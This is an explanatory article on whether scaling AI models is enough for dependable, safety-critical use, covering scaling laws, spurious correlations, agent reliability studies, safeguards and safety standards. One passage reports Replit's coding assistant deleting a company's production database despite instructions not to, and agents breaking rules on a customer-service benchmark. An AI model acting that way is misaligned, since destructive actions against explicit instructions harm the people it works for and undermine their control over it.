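# Is scale enough for safe and reliable AI, or must training select what a model learns?

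## What is meant by scale, and what is an unwanted learned pattern?

The artificial intelligence (AI) models now in general use are large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a leading model has billions of them or more. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by working through examples. The scale of a model is the number of its parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. For most of the past decade, advances came largely from increasing these quantities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

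Larger models answer more questions correctly, but researchers disagree about whether they also become dependable enough for work in which failure has serious consequences. Models pick up many unwanted learned patterns from their data, meaning anything their developers did not want them to learn, such as the steps for making a weapon or a habit of judging an object by its background. The dispute is over whether more scale will make these patterns harmless or whether developers also need targeted training. Targeted training is any method that selects what a model learns by choosing its data, changing its objective or altering its updates.

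### How training works

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. In a network for images, the early layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. These features emerge from training and are not chosen by the developers.

Training repeats a short cycle. The network takes in a small batch of examples and produces an answer for each. A loss function scores each answer, with higher scores for worse answers. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the answer is a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training software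 averages the loss over the batch and computes the gradient, which measures how that average would change with a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch.

Over the whole training set, this procedure reduces an average:

(1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁) + ℓ(x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ)]

Here n is the number of examples, x is an input, y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss on one example. Statisticians call the method empirical risk minimisation. Each example counts once in the sum, so a type of case that makes up 1 percent of the data supplies only 1 percent of the terms. The sum depends only on the network's answers, so a network that gets them right for a bad reason scores as well as one that gets them right for a good reason.

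Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses broad data from across the internet. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a product. Developers may fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, specific dataset. They may also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's better outputs based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

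A trained model also uses computation each time it answers a question. This inference computation is separate from scale, and "reasoning" models use a lot of it to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference computation rather than from larger models alone.

### What a scaling law predicts

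Pretraining loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers can forecast it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. These two terms shrink as scale grows, while E stays the same.

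Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original values fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. Their estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.974. Doubling both quantities takes roughly four times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.940. The improvement is small but predictable, and each further doubling lowers the loss by less.

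Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula is also off by several percent where model size and data are most out of proportion, because it treats the two as independent. They raise the sum A/N^a + B/D^b to an additional exponent. On the largest held-out runs, this cut the average error from 5.17 to 0.70 percent in one set of experiments, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent in another.

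Even with these refinements, L still measures average loss on data like the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues could use training loss to estimate loss on fresh text because their models had not yet finished a first pass through the text, and the fresh text would come from the same sources. A fall from 1.974 to 1.940 might reflect slightly better prediction everywhere, or a larger gain on common material and none on rare material. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance even on ordinary language tasks.

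### How a high average can hide a failing group

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell city cars from country cars. The car itself is the intended feature, meaning the feature the model should base its answer on. In 96 percent of the training photographs, the background matches the car, so a model could answer correctly 96 percent of the time using only the background. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can fail in use. The table gives invented results for such a model on 1,000 new photographs with the same mix as the training set.

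| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car in a city | 480 | 475 | 99.0% |
| Country car in the country | 480 | 475 | 99.0% |
| City car in the country | 20 | 11 | 55.0% |
| Country car in a city | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 969 | 96.9% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.9 percent, but its worst-group accuracy, measured on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40 percent. It barely beats a rule that ignores the car, though anyone who saw only the bottom row would think it was a good classifier.

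A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If the four groups were equally common in use, the same model would score about 73 percent. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) describes this as a subpopulation shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change. Other shifts introduce cases that were missing from the training data, such as cars under snow, and the table does not show how accurate the model would be on those. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation, since it covers only the groups that someone has defined.

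Real networks show gaps of this size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared over water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on new images and 60.0 percent on its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the men are blond, a network that classified hair colour scored 94.8 percent on average and 41.1 percent on its worst group. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images in every group, so their training accuracy did not reveal these gaps.

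Waterbirds is an artificial test with an exaggerated correlation, and these were small models by present standards. But the result has held up. Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 57.3 percent worst-group accuracy on the same dataset before applying a remedy. The problem also occurs without pasted backgrounds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), cites networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal markers in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Sagawa and colleagues give an example from text, in which a model must judge whether two sentences contradict each other. Words such as "never" are so common in the contradictory training pairs that a model can use them instead of comparing the meanings.

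### Three kinds of unwanted pattern

A spurious correlation makes a model wrong in cases where the correlation doesn't hold. An unwanted behaviour is a different kind of fault, something the model does that its developers did not ask for, even when its answer is right. Thomas McGrath gives a deliberately simple example in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), an essay for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. A model trained on worked mathematics written in pirate speech gets better at mathematics, but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

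The last kind is hazardous knowledge, which may be entirely correct but is unwanted because of what a user could do with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

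A remedy for one kind of unwanted pattern may not work for another. Balancing the four groups of car photographs weakens the link between background and label, but balancing will not help with a recipe for a toxin, which is equally accurate in every context. Data filtering, the removal of chosen documents or words before training, may keep a hazardous subject out of a model if developers can identify the documents that contain it. Filtering out the pirate texts, however, would remove the mathematics along with the accent. Developers could instead write new solutions in plain English, as McGrath points out, but only because they already know which habit they want to avoid.

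The tests for success differ too. A model free of the spurious correlation should recognise a country car in a city, while a model trained out of the unwanted behaviour should no longer produce it in normal use. The standard is higher for hazardous knowledge, because a model that merely declines to give the information still has it, and a malicious user will try to extract it.

### The main positions

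One view is that scale alone will make AI dependable. Loss falls predictably as models grow, and larger, more varied datasets contain more rare cases. Supporters can also cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods that exploit more computation win in the long run. Few developers rely on scale alone, since they also filter their data and put a lot of work into post-training.

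Others accept that scale raises average accuracy but expect the brittleness to remain. Allen Schmaltz, who develops methods for estimating how uncertain a model is, argues on the forum LessWrong that averages over a test set do not help a user judge a single answer, especially when the data has shifted. He wants models that can recognise unfamiliar cases and withhold a decision, and he promotes his own estimators for this. His claim that brittleness and poor uncertainty estimates rule out most real-world uses is hard to reconcile with the nearly one billion people who now use these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a narrower and better-supported claim, that current techniques reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. This camp and the first disagree about whether errors on rare and shifted cases fall as fast as the average error,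 which is an empirical question.

A third view is that scale is necessary, but training must also select what a model learns. Goodfire describes its mission as building safe and powerful AI "not by scaling alone", and McGrath calls the company's staff "deep believers in scaling". He argues that large networks absorb everything in a dataset, wanted or not, so developers should inspect what each example would teach and choose what to keep. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument because it offers customers a platform for designing models this way. Researchers who filter data or change the training objective hold the same general position but don't use Goodfire's method.

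The last position is that dependability should come from the system around the model. Developers can filter inputs and outputs and monitor a product after release, so that harm occurs only if several safeguards fail at once. This approach is called "defence-in-depth", and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers were adopting it across training, deployment and monitoring. It does not require a flawless model, and targeted training can be one of its layers. However, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Filters also cannot detect some errors, such as a wrong reading of an X-ray, which looks much like a correct one.

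## How dependable must a model be for mission-critical use, and how can that be shown?

Whether developers can build a dependable system around an imperfect model depends on how often that system may fail. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could harm people, property or the environment, as with flight controls, train brakes and ventilators. "Mission-critical" is a looser term that also covers systems a company or an army cannot do its work without. Neither term implies a fixed accuracy. Safety engineers estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, combine the two into a measure of risk, and compare it with the tolerable risk, the level society accepts in that setting.

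Society accepts very little risk from airliners. At the accident rate of 2022, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists. The Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues cite this target in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) as an example of the standards that AI has not yet had to meet. American traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, that is about three deaths per 10 million hours, or 300 times the aviation target. A driverless car could therefore be as safe as human drivers and still fall far short of what regulators expect of an aircraft.

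### From 97 percent to one in a billion

The National Academies committee compared these standards with the accuracy of image recognition. The best network it cites labels 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a widely used test of object recognition, while safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee called this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, said at a webinar that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, but safety engineers want errors of 10⁻⁹.

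The 3 percent is the share of images that a network gets wrong, while the aviation target is a rate of catastrophes per hour of flight. A car camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a network with a 3 percent error rate would mislabel 1,080 of them. Most of those errors might do no harm, because the camera would photograph the same object again a moment later. But if the network has never learned to recognise a type of obstacle, it may miss it in every picture. How many wrong labels lead to an accident depends on the rest of the car.

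The comparison is also dated, since the 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and the committee covered knowledge up to the end of 2024. The committee also focused on physical systems such as cars and power grids rather than chatbots. Even so, a rough calculation shows how much more data scale alone would need. Suppose the error rate fell as quickly as the data term in the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, which is proportional to 1/D^0.3658, where D is the amount of training data. Cutting errors from 3 percent to one in a billion, a factor of 30 million, would then take about 3 × 10²⁰ times as much data. With a more favourable exponent of 0.5, it would still take about 10¹⁵ times as much. These figures are only illustrative, because the law describes the loss of language models, not the errors of image networks. They also leave out errors that more data cannot remove, such as those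 caused by an object hidden behind a truck.

The National Academies committee attributes the gap mainly to training that favours common cases over rare ones, the weakness that worst-group accuracy measures. This weakness shows up in use when the mix of cases changes, for example when a university hospital's imaging system moves to a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. The committee also gives an example from drone racing. A drone trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed the trained drones once the organisers altered the track slightly.

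### How much testing is enough?

Even if a model met the aviation standard, its developers would struggle to prove it by testing. Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

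The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 10,000 would take 34 years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

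Matching human drivers is a more realistic goal. If the benchmark is one death per 100 million miles, then by the same formula a company would need 300 million miles without a death, which a large commercial fleet can drive. Crashes that cause injury or damage are much more common than deaths, so a company can compare its rates of those crashes with human drivers' rates after far fewer miles.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testing conditions match those in use, and both assumptions often fail. A million hours on the same dry motorways provide much less information than a million hours on varied roads, because a weakness that did not matter in the first hour probably won't matter in the next. The motorway hours also provide no evidence about driving in snow. In addition, the count applies to only one version of the model. After retraining, the old hours are evidence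 about the new model only if the developer can show that the change did not affect safety. Yet the National Academies committee wants developers to retrain repeatedly, because a system working in the open world will keep encountering new kinds of vehicles and obstacles.

A mathematical proof would avoid the need for billions of hours of testing. Some methods can prove that a neural network will keep its answer when an image changes by less than a set amount. The National Academies committee found that these methods worked on small networks and simple image collections, but were orders of magnitude short of handling the models used for perception. The committee did not consider them feasible for large language models. The proofs also cover only small changes to pixels, not the changes in weather that a car is more likely to meet.

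### Small errors in long tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser or a database. It has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question, because its task takes many steps. If every step must succeed and each succeeds independently with probability q, the agent completes all k steps with probability qᵏ. An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

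| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The length of task an agent can manage depends heavily on the success rate its user demands. An agent with a 99 percent chance of completing each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, but for an 80 percent chance of finishing, the task can be no longer than 22 steps.

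Real steps are rarely independent. An agent can notice a mistake and try again, which raises its success rate above the figures in the table. An early mistake can also ruin all the later work, even if the agent does that work correctly, as when it opens the wrong customer's account. If failures cluster in particular tasks, an agent can complete far more tasks with the same success rate per step. An agent that gets every step right in 99 percent of its tasks, and every step wrong in the rest, has a 99 percent success rate per step and completes 99 percent of its tasks, instead of the 37 percent expected if steps were independent. Both kinds of agent have the same average per step, so researchers have to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell them apart.

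### How consistent are current agents?

Jason Droege, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* that customers had told him about AI products that usually worked beautifully but could also make huge mistakes, which put people off adopting them. Droege sells services meant to fix this, so his account is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the problem directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding information online and working with files. They also attempted the 26 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench that earlier reviewers had checked for errors.

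The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they used this formula:

C = (1/T) × [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²]

T is the number of tasks, and each p is the share of runs in which the agent solved that task. Five successes out of five give a task a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Two agents with 80 percent accuracy can therefore score very differently. One that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the others gets 1, while one that solves each task in four runs out of five gets 0.36. The first agent is easier to use safely, because its operator can find out which tasks not to give it.

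Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency of results remained low across all the models. Most agents performed well despite broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

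Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and less likely to break rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain some of the pattern. A model that fails a task in every run scores 1, while a better model that solves it in two runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency can therefore fall before it rises as models improve from always failing a task to always solving it.

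The study also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the newer models had different post-training and used more inference computation. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but again accuracy improved more than reliability. The results come from two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, so other setups might do better. They are still evidence against the idea that models automatically become more consistent as they become more accurate.

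The effect of size is clearer when the models compared come from the same family. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a US policy think tank, describes an October 2025 study that changed only the character separating the examples in a prompt. The larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive to this trivial change. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was more brittle than the version with 8 billion, and on one benchmark its accuracy dropped by 40 percent when a question mark replaced an exclamation mark. These are 2024 models, and developers may since have fixed this weakness. But the experiment shows that a ninefold increase in parameters can raise accuracy without making a model more robust.

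What an agent does when it fails also matters more than how often it fails. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures such risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violation. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The researchers leave the risk measure out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that caused the most severe type of harm in 1 percent of its tasks would still score 0.99 for safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes agent failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. For agents that act on the outside world, it adds recoverability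 and governability to the qualities that developers should test.

### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A model with a 3 percent error rate would be much more useful if it could pick out the cases it was likely to get wrong. If it passed the 20 percent of cases it was least certain about to a person, and those contained 90 percent of its errors, its error rate on the rest would be below 0.4 percent. The National Academies committee therefore puts uncertainty first among the four qualities it wants from a machine-learning component. High accuracy should be guaranteed when the component reports low uncertainty, and a safeguard should be triggered when it reports high uncertainty.

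The committee also wants components to detect inputs outside their competence, such as an X-ray that shows a disease missing from the training data, and to remain accurate under a known range of disturbances. Engineers should be able to trace an error to the training data behind it or to the component being used outside its intended conditions. According to the committee, the size of the largest models and their datasets has made such tracing virtually impossible.

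Useful uncertainty estimates need both calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It discriminates if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and attaches 80 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. A company that wanted to send only the doubtful cases to its staff could therefore not count on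 a newer model to choose them better.

Unfamiliar cases are harder still. Software for detecting them compares a new input with the model's internal representation of its training data. The National Academies committee points out that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. A classifier trained to separate cars from bicycles might never learn a feature that distinguishes an electric scooter from both, and the software would then fail to detect that the scooter is new. Developers try to prevent this by training on more varied data, so scale does help here. But they cannot guarantee that the data varies in every way that will matter, or check this before the system is in use. Schmaltz's proposal that models should withhold a decision in unfamiliar cases has the same problem, because those cases must first be detected.

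### Building a dependable system from an imperfect model

Safety engineers do not expect every component to meet the standard for the whole system. The National Academies committee assumes that machine-learning components will always make some mistakes and asks engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate anyway.

They can start by narrowing the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may work. A driverless car might run only on motorways, by day and in good weather. This restriction reduces the number of situations that the training data must cover, but machine learning developers habitually build one model for all environments. The car then needs a detector that recognises when the car is about to leave its domain. If that detector uses a camera and a neural network to check for fog, it will make errors too.

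The National Academies committee recommends that engineers list the situations the system will face within its domain, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and decide how much data the model needs for each and how accurate it must be. They can estimate the amount of data from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the quantity of training data and often follows a scaling law. This uses scale more selectively than adding whatever data is available, because the engineers collect the most data where an error would do the most harm. They can also change the training objective so that errors in dangerous situations are penalized more heavily. A separate team should specify and collect the test data, so that the developers' blind spots don't carry over into the tests.

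The committee also wants tests for spurious correlations, which it treats as a safety problem. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs found that it relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Testers can catch this by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes, and developers who anticipate the correlation can remove it from the training data. Both methods work only for correlations that someone has thought of. The committee's stated goal is to guarantee that everything the model has learned has a causal basis, but it lists practical methods for achieving this as a gap in research.

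Redundancy means using several components for the same job in case one fails. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from something that affects both, such as heavy snow, both will miss about one obstacle in 10,000. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs are even less likely to fail independently, because they can learn the same spurious correlation. A second copy of a model, or a larger model trained on the same data, is therefore a poor check on the first. A radar or a simple rule about stopping distances provides better protection because it can fail for different reasons.

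A monitor checks for signs that a component is making a mistake, and a fallback is the safer behaviour that then takes over. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down to give the camera more time and a closer view. An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying. An agent that works on a computer often relies instead on a person to approve its actions before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such review has allowed coding assistants to spread despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a good assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

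The developer combines the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. For example, a developer might claim that a car will not hit a pedestrian at a crossing, and support this with the results for that situation, the failure rates of the sensors and tests of the emergency brakes. This method replaces one impossible demonstration, billions of hours without a failure, with many smaller ones. Its weak point is the assumption that the parts fail independently, which the developer must also defend.

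### When the fallback fails: Waymo in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis have most of these safeguards. They operate only in certain cities, combine cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and can call on remote staff when the software cannot resolve a situation. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Some of the cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service for the day. According to Carchidi, the sudden wave of stoppages appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff.

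Stopping is a reasonable fallback when one car can't handle a situation. It works less well when many cars stop at once, because they can block a street and they all need help from the same people. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs help 1 percent of the time. If the requests are independent, about ten cars will need help at any moment, and the number will almost never exceed 25. In a power cut the requests are not independent, because hundreds of cars can have the same problem within minutes. The cars also run similar software, so a situation that one can't handle is likely to be a problem for the others.

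More training data might teach the cars to handle dark traffic signals if it included enough examples. But the data alone would not show how many remote staff the company needs in a city-wide emergency, which the company has to work out when it plans the whole service. The incident also does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. That would require comparing crash rates on similar roads.

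Carchidi objects more broadly to relying on safeguards. A model that makes more errors than engineers normally accept from a component endangers the system, he argues, and isolating it so thoroughly that its errors don't matter removes most of the benefit of using it. He recommends that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In one of his examples, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of a set of block-stacking puzzles in 2024 but only 23.63 percent of versions that needed at least 20 steps. A traditional planning program solved all of them and could guarantee that its answers were correct.

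The objection is strongest where no independent check exists, as can happen with a misread X-ray. It is weaker for driving, where radar can detect what a camera misses and a car can slow down when its predictions are uncertain. Block-stacking also suits a planning program unusually well because someone has already written down all the rules, whereas no one can write equivalent rules for recognising a pedestrian. The National Academies committee notes that neuro-symbolic systems have worked mainly in simulated environments and have trouble generalising to new tasks. They may be useful for checking a neural network, but their guarantees cover only the parts of a problem that engineers can describe exactly.

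### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades systems by how much depends on them, usually from safety integrity level 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy and stricter testing. The standard's methods for software rely on engineers writing down what each part should do and checking the code against it. A neural network has no such specification beyond its training examples, which cannot cover every possible input.

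ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, fits machine learning better. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the vehicle meets a situation it can't handle. A network that mistakes a dog in the snow for a bear is working as built, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to assemble a safety case and keep it up to date. Guidance specific to AI is less settled. In 2024 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, and the National Academies committee found that many existing standards did not directly address machine learning and that some prohibited certain uses of it. In aviation, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, proposes what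 evidence certification should require. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these engineering practices into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Once those duties apply, Article 10 will require training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must reflect the system's intended setting, and developers must check it for gaps and for biases that could affect health or safety. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and they will have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate, so developers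 will have to justify the level they consider appropriate.

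## What is the case for relying on scale?

If scaling alone made models dependable, developers could meet strict safety requirements without deciding in advance what each model should learn. Many people expect it to, because scaling has already solved problems that specialists worked on for decades. Researchers have also tested the idea more directly by measuring how well image models handle unfamiliar pictures and how language models of different sizes learn rare tasks.

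### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It rests on four observations about the history of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold a system back.
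4. The breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that use more computation, through search or learning.

In 1997, a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. Most researchers in the field had been trying to encode human understanding of the game instead. Programs did the same in Go 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

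Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation gets the best results by adding human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. On this view, teaching an image model to ignore backgrounds adds human knowledge that larger models will make unnecessary. Research on distribution shift offers some support. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched specialised methods.

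Sutton's examples are about capability, however, and don't easily extend to dependability. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov and still won the match, but no airline would accept a flight control system that failed once in six flights. Chess and Go also have fixed rules, so a program plays the same game in a match as in training, whereas a hospital's imaging system may receive images unlike those it was trained on. Deep Blue also searched while choosing its moves, so it is an example of inference computation more than of scale.

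Sutton's essay is also partly compatible with targeted training. He objects to building in what people have discovered, but he wants general methods that can make discoveries. A method that automatically finds the examples a model handles badly, and trains on them more, could also improve with more computation. Sutton also accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, which matters to a hospital that needs a reliable system this year.

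### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training data, to measure its ordinary accuracy, and on images from a different source, such as photographs taken by satellites in later years or by wildlife cameras in new places. Then they plotted the two accuracies against each other.

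For most of the shifts they studied, the points fell close to a straight line:

z(accuracy under shift) = m × z(ordinary accuracy) + c

Here z converts an accuracy into a position on a standard bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, and m and c are the slope and height of the line. One test used ImageNet-V2, a set of pictures that other researchers gathered by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet. For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in converted accuracy on this set. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, changing a model's size, its training time, or the share of the images it was trained on (from 1 to 80 percent) moved it along the line but not off it.

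This supports relying on scale, because whatever raises ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy under shift. But along the line, accuracy under shift is still lower than ordinary accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2. The table shows a hypothetical model that starts with a loss of this size and improves along a line with a slope of 1, chosen for simplicity.

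| Ordinary error | Error under shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 |

Both error rates fall, so the better model is safer in both settings. But the error under shift falls more slowly, so a developer who measured only the ordinary error would underestimate the error under shift by a growing factor.

Under some shifts, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new data did not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Networks with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new slides. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A network's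 ordinary accuracy was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at the new hospital.

### Why was CLIP more robust?

Image models trained to match pictures with captions did better than the line predicted. The best known is CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. It lost only about 6 percentage points on ImageNet-V2. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness and calculate it as the model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts. If the line predicts 63 percent and a model scores 69 percent, its effective robustness is 6 points.

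CLIP had far more training images than earlier models, a wider variety of them, captions instead of category labels, and a different loss function. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to separate these causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. They trained some networks on the pictures and captions, using CLIP's method, and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The caption-trained networks stayed close to the old line, so captions and the new loss function had not caused CLIP's departure from it.

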